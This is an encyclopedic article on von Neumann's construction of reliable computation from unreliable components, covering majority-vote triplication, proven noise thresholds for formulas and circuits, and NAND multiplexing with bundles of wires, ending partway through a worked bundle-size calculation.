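# Von Neumann's construction of reliable computation from unreliable components

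## Why errors accumulate in a large computation

Every physical computer is made of parts that occasionally give the wrong output. The theory of reliable computation from unreliable components is about whether such parts can be arranged so that the machine still computes correctly, however large it grows. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the logical design of early electronic computers, gave the founding answer in a set of lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He showed that a machine of any size can compute reliably if its parts are good enough and the design uses many of them where one perfect part would do.

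Computers of the time ran on vacuum tubes, and their builders dealt with failures mainly by making each part as reliable as they could. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, observed that a single error in a component, a wire or a program would typically produce "complete gibberish". A brain, however, keeps working remarkably well with large parts of it damaged, even though its neurons seem individually unreliable.

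### Gates, circuits and formulas

The machines in this theory are networks of gates. A gate computes a logical function of a few inputs and delivers one output, and every input and output is either on or off. Von Neumann called gates "organs"; later writers say gate or component. A NAND gate has two inputs, and its output is off only when both inputs are on. A majority gate usually has three inputs, and its output matches at least two of them. Von Neumann showed that either kind of gate can be used without the other to build any logical function. Majority gates alone cannot turn an on into an off, so a network of them carries each signal on a pair of wires in opposite states and keeps a few other wires permanently on or off.

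A circuit is a network of gates in which no signal returns to a gate it has passed. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. For example, four NAND gates can test whether two inputs, a and b, differ. Gate 1 takes a and b. Gate 2 takes a and the output of gate 1, and gate 3 takes b and the output of gate 1. Gate 4 takes the outputs of gates 2 and 3, and its output is on exactly when a and b differ. This circuit has size 4 and depth 3.

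In the four-gate circuit above, the output of gate 1 feeds both gate 2 and gate 3, so one failure of gate 1 can spoil the outputs of both. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) defines a formula as a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. The gates therefore form a tree, though each original input may enter at any number of points. Turning the circuit above into a formula means building gate 1 twice, for a size of 5. In a formula, the wires that arrive at a gate come from separate sets of gates, so if gates fail independently, the errors on those wires are independent too.

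### Two error rates

The component error rate, ε, is the probability that a gate fails in one operation. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) defines failure as giving the opposite of the output that a perfect gate would give for the same inputs. A gate that correctly processes wrong inputs has not failed, even though its output may be wrong.

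Von Neumann gave every gate the same error probability ε and assumed that gates fail independently, so one gate's failure does not change the probability that another fails. He conceded that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he used the simpler assumption for this analysis. He also assumed that ε is below 1/2, which loses no generality because a gate that is wrong more than half the time computes the opposite function correctly more than half the time.

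The system error rate, δ, is the probability that the machine's final output is wrong on the worst input, not on an average one. Suppose ε is 1% in the four-gate circuit. The worst input is a and b both on. A failure in any one of the four gates then flips the final output, and the circuit errs 3.9% of the time, so its δ is 3.9%. When a and b are both off, the circuit errs about 3% of the time, because a failure in gate 1 does no harm. Gates 2 and 3 each already have an off input and turn on regardless.

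### How the errors build up

That 3.9% is just under 4 × 1%, and a similar limit applies to any circuit. The output can be wrong only if at least one gate fails, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. A circuit of L gates therefore fails with probability at most Lε, even if the gate failures are not independent. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, calls this a crude bound and points out that it becomes uninformative when L grows while ε stays fixed. With ε at one in a million, a circuit of a thousand gates errs at most 0.1% of the time, but for a circuit of a million gates the bound is 100%, which every probability satisfies.

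Each time a part operates, it has a chance to fail, and a real machine quickly accumulates a very large number of operations. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds, and asked for an average of 8 hours between errors. In 8 hours the tubes operate about 1.4 × 10¹³ times in total. If any one failure can spoil the result, the probability of failure per operation can be no higher than about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

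An uninformative bound is not yet proof that the machine does badly. For that von Neumann used the simplest memory he could build, a gate whose output loops back to its own input, so that once on it should stay on. Let ρ be the probability that the gate is still on after some number of cycles. After one more cycle it is on if it was on and worked, or if it was off and failed, which gives

ρ(next) = (1 − ε)ρ + ε(1 − ρ).

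Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives ρ(next) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(ρ − 1/2), so each cycle shrinks the distance from 1/2 by the same factor. With ε at 0.1%, a memory that started in the on state is wrong 9% of the time after 100 cycles and 43% of the time after 1,000. After 10,000 cycles, its probability of being wrong is within about a billionth of 50%. A row of 10,000 gates that merely pass a signal along behaves the same way, so feedback is not the cause. Von Neumann describes the result at this point as irrelevant, which is worse than incorrect, because an output that is always wrong can be inverted to recover the answer, while one that is wrong half the time gives no information about the input.

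Gates with several inputs make matters worse, since each input brings its own errors. Let the three wires that enter a majority gate be wrong with probabilities of at most η₁, η₂ and η₃. The output can be wrong only if the gate fails or some wire is wrong, so its error probability is at most

ε + η₁ + η₂ + η₃.

A single wrong input wire can make the majority wrong. If the correct inputs are on, on and off, the majority is on, but an error in either of the first two turns it off.

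When such gates are stacked in layers, with ε at 0.1% and perfect inputs to the first layer, the error bound is 0.1% after one layer. Each further layer triples the bound and adds another 0.1%, giving 0.4%, 1.3%, 4.0%, 12.1% and 36.4% for layers two through six, and more than 100% at the seventh. This matches the Lε bound, since a full tree of seven layers contains 1,093 gates and 1,093 × 0.1% is 109.3%. The bound is somewhat higher than necessary. At least two of the three correct inputs must agree, and if those two arrive intact, the third cannot change the majority, so only two of the η terms are needed. The bound then roughly doubles per layer instead of tripling, but it still passes 100% at the tenth layer, which is of little help for a computation thousands of steps deep.

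The sum does not fully apply when all three wires are supposed to carry the same value, because two correct wires outvote a single wrong one. Von Neumann's first construction repeatedly creates this situation.

### The last gate

A machine's answer comes out of a final gate, which fails with probability ε like any other gate. Let q be the probability that the inputs to this gate would make a perfect gate give the wrong answer. The actual output is wrong if the inputs are bad and the gate works, or if the inputs are good and the gate fails, so the probability of error is ε + (1 − 2ε)q. Since ε is below 1/2, this is never less than ε, and it equals ε only when q = 0. If gates fail once in 200 operations, no circuit with a single output wire can be right more than 99.5% of the time.

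Shannon described the same difficulty in terms of voting. If one runs the calculation many times and takes a majority vote, unreliable parts must also take the vote, so one needs votes on the votes, and so on without end. Von Neumann called the lower limit of ε on the error probability an "apparent limitation" because it applies only when a single wire carries the answer. His second construction avoids the limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires.

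### What "reliable" means

With a single output wire, then, δ cannot be made arbitrarily small. Instead, a given kind of gate with a given ε is said to permit reliable computation if there is some fixed number below 1/2 such that every logical function, however large the circuit it needs, has a design whose δ is at most that number. Pippenger states von Neumann's result in this form, for independent failures and a sufficiently small ε. How small ε must be depends on the gates and on the shape of the network. For formulas made of three-input gates, Hajek and Weller proved that it must be below 1/6.

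An error probability δ of 0.4 is poor reliability for a single run, but it is a demanding bound to meet however large the machine is. Without redundancy, the only guarantee comes from keeping Lε small, so a machine with ten times as many gates needs gates with one-tenth the error probability. Reliable computation in the theorists' sense means that the same mediocre gates suffice at any size. If δ is below 1/2 by a fixed margin, a user outside the machine who can count without error can run it repeatedly and take the more common answer. If failures in separate runs are independent, the number of runs needed for a given confidence does not grow with the machine.

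### The origin of the 1956 paper

The problem came out of military research. In the summer of 1951, during the Korean War, the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann joined a classified project at the University of Illinois connected with radar defence against air attack. In *Work on Radar System at the University of Illinois*, an interview recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann recalled that the university's Control Systems Laboratory had also invited biologists and people from cybernetics. Sid Dancoff, who had brought in the two physicists, set them the problem of making a reliable computer out of very unreliable tubes.

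Gell-Mann described their attempt in another part of the interview, Web of Stories' *Trying to make a reliable computer out of unreliable parts*. They would do each step three times, take a majority vote, and repeat the process many times, with the voting units connected more or less at random. They considered the extreme case of units that are right only slightly more than half the time, and hoped to prove that reliability would improve exponentially as they added units. Von Neumann, who came as a paid consultant for a day or so, solved the cubic equation for the majority voter in his head and endorsed the exponential idea, but did not prove it.

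The following January he gave five lectures at the California Institute of Technology, and he prepared the text from notes taken by R. S. Pierce. In the text, von Neumann thanks Brueckner and Gell-Mann for "some important stimuli" and credits them with suggesting the NAND gate, which logicians call the Sheffer stroke, as a universal component. Gell-Mann remembered being credited for the majority voter, and felt that the credit left out the general idea, which he thought was theirs and partly Dancoff's. His memory of the acknowledgement, 46 years after the event, does not match the printed one. But *Keith Brueckner (1924–2014). A biographical memoir* (2023) also counts the two physicists as contributors to the work.

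Princeton University Press published the lectures in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, edited by Shannon and John McCarthy, so most later papers cite them under that year. Michael Godfrey, who prepared a modern edition, considers the 1952 typescript more accurate because the printing introduced errors into several figures.

Von Neumann held that error is "an essential part of the process" of computation, as important to a machine's design as its intended logic, and that it deserved a thermodynamical theory like the one Leo Szilard and Shannon had given for information. Shannon's measure of information has the same mathematical form as the entropy of a physical system, and the memory loop that drifts towards 1/2 resembles a body that cools to room temperature and keeps no trace of how hot it once was. But von Neumann had no such theory of error, and he called his own treatment unsatisfactory and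 ad hoc.

People who want to oversee AI systems by combining many fallible AI judgments took an interest in von Neumann's construction because errors can accumulate in their systems in the same way. Capability amplification, for example, combines many calls to a weak AI agent into a slower but more capable one. Distillation then trains a fast model to imitate the result. If each call has a small chance of going badly wrong, a combination of thousands of calls can have a large chance of doing so. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a framework for populations of small language models, rates von Neumann's result as deeper than the classical theorems on majority voting because it covers computations of many steps, with correction between the steps and not only a vote at the end.

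## Majority voting and the highest error rate it can tolerate

Von Neumann first controlled errors by building the same network three times, giving each copy the same inputs, and using a majority gate to output the value on which at least two copies agree. The majority gate is itself unreliable, so the vote removes some errors and adds others. It can remove more than it adds only if the gate fails less than one time in six. Hajek and Weller later proved the same limit for all formulas built from three-input gates. For general circuits, theorists have so far found only a range that contains the limit.

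### One vote among three copies

Suppose each of the three copies is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If the voting component itself makes no errors, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or when all three are, which has probability η³. The sum is 3η² − 2η³, so if each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

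The real majority gate also fails with probability ε. The earlier formula for a final gate, ε + (1 − 2ε)q, applies here with q = 3η² − 2η³, so the new error rate is

f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 1% and η at 10%, one vote reduces the error rate to 3.7%. Building that arrangement three times and voting again gives 1.4%, and further rounds give 1.06% and 1.03%. The improvement stops slightly above the error rate of the gate itself. With ε at 20%, the same procedure raises the error rate from 10% to 21.7%, then 27.2%, then 30.9%, and it keeps climbing towards 50%.

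The levels at which the process can come to rest are the solutions of f(η) = η. One of them is always 1/2, because a majority of three coin flips is just another coin flip. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation with the roots

η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

If ε is below 1/6, both roots are real and differ from 1/2. The smaller root, η₀, is stable, and any error rate that starts below 1/2 moves towards it. Error rates above 1/2 move towards the larger root, 1 − η₀, so voting preserves a value that is wrong more often than right. For small ε, η₀ is approximately ε + 3ε², so a gate that fails 1% of the time settles at an error rate of about 1.03%. The approximation gets worse as ε grows. A gate that fails 8% of the time settles near 10.7%, and one that fails 16% of the time settles near 38%, which is stable but not very useful for a single run. If ε is 1/6 or more, 1/2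 is the only fixed point, and every round of voting raises an error rate that is below 1/2.

The value 1/6 comes from the effect of voting on copies that are barely better than coin flips. Copies that are each wrong 49% of the time have an advantage of one percentage point over a coin flip. A perfect vote among three raises that advantage by half, to 1.5 points. A gate that fails with probability ε then multiplies the advantage by 1 − 2ε, so the vote helps only if 3/2 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which means ε must be below 1/6. Better copies gain proportionally less. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect vote raises the advantage from 40 points to 47.2, a factor of only 1.18. A gate that is too noisy to improve copies at 49% therefore cannot improve more accurate copies either.

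### Alternating computation with correction

So far the machine has only preserved a value. A computing gate receives wires that carry different values, so their errors can add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann therefore alternated correcting steps with computing steps. In a correcting step, majority gates vote among three copies of the same value. In a computing step, a majority gate performs one operation of the original network on corrected copies of three different values.

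If the wires before correction are wrong with probability at most η, correction reduces this to at most f(η), and the computing gate then raises it to at most ε + 3f(η). The error stays under control at any depth if there is some η for which

ε + 3f(η) ≤ η.

With ε at 0.4%, an η of 2% satisfies the condition. Correction reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.52%, and computing raises it to at most 1.95%, so the next round also starts with an error rate of no more than 2%. With ε at 1%, no η below 1/2 satisfies the condition. Von Neumann calculated that it can hold only if ε is below 0.73%, and that η is 6% at that limit.

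The 0.73% limit is much lower than 1/6 mainly because the design allows only one round of voting per computing step, and von Neumann wrote that the figure "has no absolute significance". More rounds would bring the wires' error rate close to η₀ before each computing step. The step would then only have to leave the error rate below 1/2, where further voting can reduce it again, so ε + 3η₀ must be less than 1/2. Hajek and Weller report that this raises the limit to 9.471%. At that ε, η₀ is about 13.5%, and the computing step raises the error rate to almost exactly 50%.

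The number of components is a harder problem. A vote helps only if the copies err independently, so each correcting step needs three separate copies of everything before it. Those copies contain correcting steps that need three copies in turn, so a network of depth μ grows by a factor of about 3^μ, or roughly 59,000 at depth 10. Von Neumann considered a depth of 160 unexceptional for an ordinary calculation. At that depth the factor is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which he noted was somewhat more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe. He called the procedure impractical. His second construction, multiplexing, avoids this growth but has its own limit on the error rate, 1.07% for NAND gates.

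### Why enough noise defeats every design

Von Neumann showed that triplication fails at an error rate of 1/6 even with majority gates in their most favourable position, but his argument did not cover other gates or other ways of connecting them. According to Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, the first proof that some error rate below 1/2 is too high for every design came 36 years later, in 1988. Nicholas Pippenger showed that formulas of k-input gates cannot compute reliably if ε is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), and Tomás Feder soon extended the result to circuits. In 1999, Evans and Schulman, in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, used a sharper measure of how signals decay to lower the limit to 1/2 − 1/(2√k). For three-input gates, this lowered it from 33.3% to 21.1%.

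These proofs all track how many bits of information the value on a wire carries about one particular input. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a simplified version of the 1999 argument in five steps.

1. Take a function that depends on n inputs. Pick one input and fix the others so that the correct answer flips whenever the chosen input flips. Then set the chosen input by a fair coin toss. If the circuit errs with probability at most δ, its output must reveal at least 1 − h(δ) bits about the coin. Here h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ), which is the uncertainty that an error rate of δ leaves. An error rate of 10% means at least 0.53 bits get through.

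2. A gate with error rate ε passes on at most a share (1 − 2ε)² of the information that its inputs hold about the coin. At ε = 10%, the share is 64%.

3. The signal can reach the output along several paths. A path through m gates contributes at most (1 − 2ε)²ᵐ bits, and the information at the output is at most the sum of these contributions. The bound holds even if the paths share gates, which is why the proof covers circuits as well as formulas.

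4. Do the same for each of the n inputs and add the results. The total is at most the sum over every path from any input to the output. A full tree of depth d has kᵈ such paths. If (1 − 2ε)² is at most 1/k, each path contributes at most 1/kᵈ, so the whole sum is at most 1. Circuits of other shapes do no better.

5. It follows that n(1 − h(δ)) is at most 1. The n inputs have to share a single bit between them. A function of 100 inputs then comes out wrong at least 44% of the time on some input, and a function of 1,000 inputs at least 48% of the time. No fixed δ below 1/2 works for all functions.

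The condition in step 4 is equivalent to ε ≥ 1/2 − 1/(2√k). Using the larger share 1 − 2ε in step 2 would give the weaker limit of Pippenger and Feder. More paths can compensate for the loss along each path, but a gate with k inputs multiplies the number of paths by at most k.

### The exact limit for formulas

This still leaves a gap for three-input gates between 9.5%, where iterated triplication stops working, and 21.1%, where no method works. Hajek and Weller closed it for formulas in 1991 by proving that reliable computation is possible at any fixed ε below 1/6 (about 16.7%) and impossible at 1/6 or above.

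Hajek and Weller's impossibility proof uses geometry instead of information theory. For a given input x, each wire has one error probability when x is off and another when x is on, and the proof treats this pair as a point in a square. A perfect copy of x is at (0, 0). A wire that is always on is at (1, 0), and one that is always off is at (0, 1). Every point on the line between those two corners represents a wire that carries no information about x. For each number a up to 1/2, Hajek and Weller took the four-sided region with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (a, a) and (1 − a, 1 − a), which narrows to that line as a rises to 1/2. They showed that if ε is at least 1/6 and all three inputs of a gate lie in the region for a, the output lies in the narrower region for f(a), where f is the same function as in the majority vote.

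The proof has to check very few of the 256 possible logical functions of three inputs. It can consider only gates whose output depends on how many inputs are on, and among those the majority gate preserves the signal best. The last L − 1 layers of a formula can take at most 3^(L−1) inputs, so a function with more inputs than that has at least one whose signal must cross L layers. On some setting of the inputs, the formula therefore errs at least as often as L rounds of majority voting would on a perfect signal. With ε at 20%, for example, any formula for a function of more than 81 inputs errs at least 35% of the time on some setting of its inputs.

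To prove that reliable computation is possible below 1/6, Hajek and Weller needed a better computing step. When the gates' error rate is close to 1/6, voting leaves wires that are wrong almost half the time, which is too often for an ordinary NAND gate. If both its inputs should be on, it gives the right answer only when both are correct, and that happens less than half the time once each is wrong more than 29% of the time. Hajek and Weller instead used a three-input gate called XNAND, which takes one copy of x and two copies of y. If the copies of y agree, the gate outputs the NAND of x and y. If they disagree, its outputs are chosen so that it is on for exactly four of the eight possible input combinations. When all three wires are wrong with the same probability η, input errors alone make the gate's output wrong with probability at most 2η(1 − η), which stays below 1/2 for every η below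 1/2. Enough rounds of voting then bring the error rate back to η₀.

In 2003, Evans and Schulman extended both halves of the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. The exact limit for formulas is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. The reasoning about near-coin-flips gives the same formula. A perfect vote among five copies multiplies a tiny advantage by 15/8 instead of 3/2, so the gate can fail up to 23.3% of the time before it cancels the gain. As k grows, the limit approaches 50%. A gate with many inputs is of course a more complicated part to build, and the theory simply assumes that it too has error rate ε.

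### Gates with two inputs

Two votes cannot produce a useful majority, so two-input gates need a different method. Evans and Pippenger (1998) studied formulas made only of NAND gates. A NAND gate that receives two copies of the same value inverts it, and a second layer of NAND gates inverts it back. The two layers can act as a restoring stage.

If each of the two copies is on with probability p, the output of the NAND gate is on with probability (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)p². Applying this formula twice gives the effect of two layers. With ε at 5%, a wire that is on more than about 61% of the time moves towards being on 91.6% of the time, and a wire below 61% moves towards 19.6%. These two stable levels stand for on and off. They are not mirror images, since an "off" wire is wrong more than twice as often as an "on" wire. The two levels exist only if (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) is greater than 3/4, which works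 out to

ε < (3 − √7)/4 ≈ 8.856%.

Evans and Pippenger proved that NAND formulas can compute any function below this limit. A cruder argument in the style of von Neumann, which adds up the possible errors, gives a limit of only 1.19%. Evans and Pippenger also showed that above their limit, NAND formulas cannot compute any function of two or more inputs if the inputs are as noisy as the result is allowed to be.

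That left open whether other two-input gates or perfect inputs could raise the limit. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that they cannot. Even with all 16 kinds of two-input gates and perfect inputs, formulas still fail at error rates of 8.856% and above. The proof tracks the strength of a signal, which is the difference that flipping one input to the formula makes to the probability that a wire is off. Some gates can strengthen a signal even when their error rate is above the limit. Unger gives the example of an OR gate that fails 10% of the time. If its two input wires are each off 80% of the time on average and each have a signal strength of 0.1, its output has a strength of 0.128. Unger therefore weighted the strength according to how often the wire is off, with larger weights for wires that are almost always or almost never off. With these weights,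 no gate at or above the limit can produce a signal stronger than the strongest one it receives.

When Unger returned to the subject in 2010, exact limits were still unknown for gates with four or any larger even number of inputs.

Two-input gates can tolerate a higher error rate if their wires carry a third value. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, studied gates that use two values for on and off and a third to signal that an error has occurred. They assumed that a failing gate outputs either of the two wrong values equally often. Two-input gates of this kind can compute any yes/no function reliably for ε below 1/6, nearly double the limit for ordinary two-input gates.

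### When better gates do harm

The constructions that reach the exact limits make the odd assumption that every gate fails with probability exactly ε. Hajek and Weller called such gates "reliably unreliable". The assumption would seem harmless, since replacing some gates with better ones should help.

The XNAND gate shows how making one input more reliable can hurt. It has three input wires, one carrying x and two carrying copies of y. Suppose x is on and y is off, so the correct output is on, and each wire is wrong 40% of the time. Before counting the gate's own failures, its output is right 52% of the time, which is enough for later voting to work with. If the wire for x becomes perfect, the output is right only when both copies of y are off, which happens 36% of the time, because errors on x no longer cancel some of the errors on y. Later votes would then settle on the wrong answer.

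Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that no design using two-input gates avoids this problem when the gates' error rate is close enough to the limit. For some error rate α below 8.856%, a function can be computed reliably by a formula whose gates all have error rate exactly α. But if the function depends on more than a certain number of inputs, an adversary who knows the design can make any formula for it fail by making some gates perfect and giving the others error rate α. A manufacturer who can promise only that no gate fails more often than α therefore cannot build reliable machines for such functions.

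The proof uses a difference in the level that separates on from off, which is 60.8% in trees of NAND gates at the noise limit but 61.8% with perfect gates. Close to the limit, a formula has to carry its signal on wires that are on slightly more or slightly less than 60.8% of the time. If the gates become perfect, both kinds of wires are below 61.8%, and both drift to the same value. Unger's adversary works through the formula in blocks of 34 layers. It makes all the gates in a block perfect if the block depends on this kind of signal and noisy otherwise, and the signal shrinks in both cases.

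The result is narrower than its title suggests because it concerns an adversary who chooses the worst combination of gates for a given design. It does not mean that a random batch of better gates would prevent reliable computation. Nor does it apply to a manufacturer who can test gates and use only those with similar error rates. Unger did not determine the smallest α for which the result holds. That value must be greater than zero, because reliable computation at a low enough error rate is possible even against stronger adversaries, who can choose when each gate fails after seeing its inputs.

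For three-input gates, Pippenger had already shown that formulas can work at error rates below 8.415%, even if some gates fail less often than the stated rate. Hajek and Weller could only place the limit under this weaker assumption between 8.415% and 1/6. The weaker assumption is more realistic for most hardware, so a designer using three-input gates has a guarantee only up to 8.415%, about half of 1/6.

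### What is known for general circuits

Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits can tolerate at least as much noise as formulas. It is not known whether they can tolerate more by using one gate's output in several places. The table compares the exact limits for formulas with the error rates at which a 1999 result by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable computation by any circuit.

| Inputs per gate | Formulas work below | No circuit works at or above |
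|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

The proofs for formulas do not apply to circuits in general, because they require the errors on a gate's input wires to be independent given x, which only formulas guarantee. Unger believed that the limits for circuits are the same as for formulas, and that the gap exists only because circuits are harder to analyse. That seems plausible, since shared gates tend to make errors coincide, which makes voting less effective. But nobody had proved it by September 2025, when Sun reviewed the subject and listed whether the 1999 bound can be improved as an open question.

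Work from 2026 has used or generalised these methods without changing the limit. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) uses Evans and Schulman's information argument to bound what a receiver built from noisy gates can reconstruct. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) develops finer measures of how much a noisy channel blurs the differences between its inputs. These measures also cover channels with more than two possible values, where the standard coefficient can fail to register any loss.

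## Multiplexing: carrying each signal on a bundle of wires

Triplication roughly triples the number of gates for every layer of depth. Von Neumann's second construction, multiplexing, copies each signal many times once and then keeps reusing the copies. Every wire of the original design becomes a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same value, and every gate becomes a small network that works on bundles. With NAND gates, each network needs 3N gates. This number does not depend directly on the machine's depth, though N has to rise slowly as the machine performs more operations. Bundles also avoid the problem of the last gate, because one gate's failure spoils only one of the N wires.

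### How to read a bundle

Any number of the wires in a bundle can be on, so the design needs a rule for what counts as a yes or a no. Von Neumann set a critical level Δ between 0 and 1/2. A bundle of N wires means yes if at least (1 − Δ)N of them are on, and no if at most ΔN are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. With 1,000 wires and Δ at 7%, for example, 930 or more wires on mean yes, 70 or fewer mean no, and a bundle with 800 wires on has malfunctioned.

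This strictness is needed even though anyone could guess the intended value of a bundle with 800 wires on. The machine has to keep computing with the bundle, and the next operation can double the share of wrong wires.

### The executive stage

The executive stage carries out the original gate's operation wire by wire. To apply a majority gate to three bundles, it uses N ordinary majority gates in parallel. The first gate takes the first wire of each bundle, the second takes the second wire of each, and so on. Their N outputs form the output bundle.

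Von Neumann showed the weakness of this stage with bundles of five wires and Δ at 1/5, so a bundle with four wires on still means yes. Suppose two of the three input bundles have four wires on and the third has none, so the majority is yes. If the first bundle's off wire is in position 1 and the second bundle's is in position 2, the gates in those two positions each receive only one input that is on, so they turn off. Although no gate has failed, the output has three wires on, which is neither a yes nor a no.

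NAND gates have the same problem. Let a share ξ of the wires in one bundle and a share η of the wires in the other be on, and suppose that chance decides which wires meet at a gate. A NAND gate is off only when both its inputs are on, so about 1 − ξη of the output wires are on. How much damage this does depends on the values that the bundles carry. If each input bundle has 7% of its wires wrong, then:

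- When both inputs should be on, the output should be off, but 13.5% of its wires are on. The errors of the two bundles have nearly added up.
- When one input should be on and the other off, 6.5% of the output wires are wrong, about as many as before.
- When both inputs should be off, only 0.5% of the output wires are wrong, because a gate goes wrong only if both its inputs do.

A designer has to plan for the worst of these cases, so the circuit must push the bundle back towards all-on or all-off before the next operation.

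### The restoring stage

A restoring stage computes nothing new. In the version with majority gates, each wire of the bundle splits into three branches, a scrambled set of connections mixes the 3N branches, and N majority gates each take three of them. If a share α of the wires is on at the start, and the gates work perfectly, the share that is on afterwards is about

3α² − 2α³.

This is the formula for a perfect vote among three copies, and it leaves α unchanged at 0, 1/2 and 1. Each vote moves any other α towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A bundle with 80% of its wires on goes to 89.6% after one vote, then 97.0%, then 99.7%. The largest correction in a single vote is 9.6 percentage points, for a bundle with about 21% of its wires wrong.

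A restoring stage votes in the same way as a triplicated machine but requires a very different amount of hardware. Triplication needs three copies of everything before the vote to supply three independent inputs. A restoring stage instead takes its inputs from three wires that already exist, and each wire takes part in three votes.

Real gates add errors, so a restoring stage can only bring a bundle close to all-on or all-off. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) gives a rule for small ε: if fewer than 5ε of the wires are wrong before the stage, fewer than 2ε are wrong after it. This is consistent with the average behaviour of majority gates, which on average leave at most about ε + 3(5ε)² of the wires wrong. That is below 2ε when ε is below 1/75.

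With NAND gates, the restoring stage splits each wire into two branches, scrambles them, and feeds them in pairs to N NAND gates. This turns a share α into 1 − α², so it also inverts the signal. A second layer inverts it back, and the two layers together give

2α² − α⁴.

The resting points are now 0, 0.618 and 1, so a bundle must have more than 61.8% of its wires on to move towards 1. A bundle with 55% on would go up to 1 in the majority version but down to 0 in this one. The off-centre threshold matters little for bundles that start near either end. One that is 93% on goes to 98.2%, and one that is 7% on goes to 1.0%.

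Von Neumann saw the same division of labour in the electronics of his day, where some vacuum tubes switched or combined signals and others only amplified them. He also pointed out that a restoring stage needs at least two stable levels, since a stage that pulled every bundle to the same level would erase the signal. A stage can have more than two levels, and he argued that bundles could in principle represent several values, or even any number between 0 and 1, which would let a machine do more with fewer parts. But precision is limited, because with 20,000 wires chance alone shifts the result of an operation by up to about 1%. After a moderate number of operations without restoration, the levels are "more likely to resemble a random sampling of numbers than mathematics".

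### Why the wires must be shuffled

The formula 3α² − 2α³ assumes that the three wires at a majority gate are wrong independently. Just after a wire splits, its three branches are identical. If all three went to the same gate, every vote would be unanimous and a wrong wire would stay wrong. Shuffling sends the branches to different gates, so each gate's three inputs come from different wires.

Von Neumann illustrated what happens without shuffling by feeding a bundle's signal back to its own start. In his example, each gate in a single layer of N NAND gates takes both inputs from its own previous output. The gate therefore alternates between on and off, and it can store one bit by being on at either the even or the odd steps. A single failure swaps the two patterns until the gate fails again. The bundle is then N separate memories, none of which can correct another. With ε at 0.5%, about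 32% of the wires are wrong after 100 steps and almost half after 500, however many wires the bundle has.

If the connections are shuffled well enough for errors to stay spread at random, the same gates, with the same error rate, keep the bundle near one of two levels. About 1.5% of the wires are on when the bundle should be off, and about 0.5% are off when it should be on. These shares stay roughly the same however long the machine runs, apart from very rare large fluctuations.

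Shuffling also makes the machine easier to analyse, because only the number of wires that are on matters, not which ones. In *Evaluating the Reliability of NAND Multiplexing with PRISM*, Norman, Parker and colleagues used this to calculate exact failure probabilities for small bundles with a program that tracks every possible state of a system. For bundles of 20 wires, a direct model of the executive stage alone had more than 10¹⁴ states. Tracking only the number of wires that were on reduced the model to 78,311 states, even with the restoring stages included. They also found a mistake in an earlier analysis, which had drawn each gate's inputs at random with replacement. Such independent draws can change the number of wires that are on, which a real shuffle cannot do, and this makes a noticeable difference in small bundles.

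It is less clear how to build the shuffle. Von Neumann thought most "complicated" permutations would do. For bundles whose size is a power of two, he suggested writing each wire's number in binary and moving the last digit to the front, so that wire 110 goes to position 011. He called this plausible but did not prove it works. Later researchers found explicit wirings to replace the random ones, though these still need connections between distant wires.

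Cruikshank and Jacobs (2016), in *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements*, considered random wiring one of the main obstacles to using multiplexing. Taken literally, it requires new random connections at every correcting step. Their alternative uses fixed connections, which can be pictured with 27 wires arranged in a cube, three along each side. Majority gates first vote along the rows, and each gate puts its result on all three wires in its row. If a gate fails, all three wires in its row are wrong. The next vote runs along the columns, so each gate takes its inputs from three different rows and can outvote the bad one. The third vote runs along the remaining direction, and then the sequence repeats with the same connections.

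### How large a bundle has to be

Von Neumann did the calculation for NAND gates. His unit has one executive layer followed by two restoring layers, so it uses 3N gates. The unit works if, given input bundles within Δ of their correct values, it produces an output bundle within Δ of its correct value. He described the results without printing the calculation, but its main part is easy to reconstruct.

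If each gate fails with probability ε, and fractions ξ and η of the wires in a layer's two input bundles are on, the fraction of its output wires that are on is about (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)ξη. With Δ = 7% and ε = 0.5%, the worst case is when both inputs should be on but only 93% of the wires in each bundle are, and the output should be off.

1. After the executive layer, 13.9% of the wires are on, so the share of wrong wires has roughly doubled.
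2. After the first restoring layer, which inverts the signal, 97.6% are on. Only 2.4% are now wrong.
3. After the second restoring layer, 5.2% are on, which is safely below 7%.

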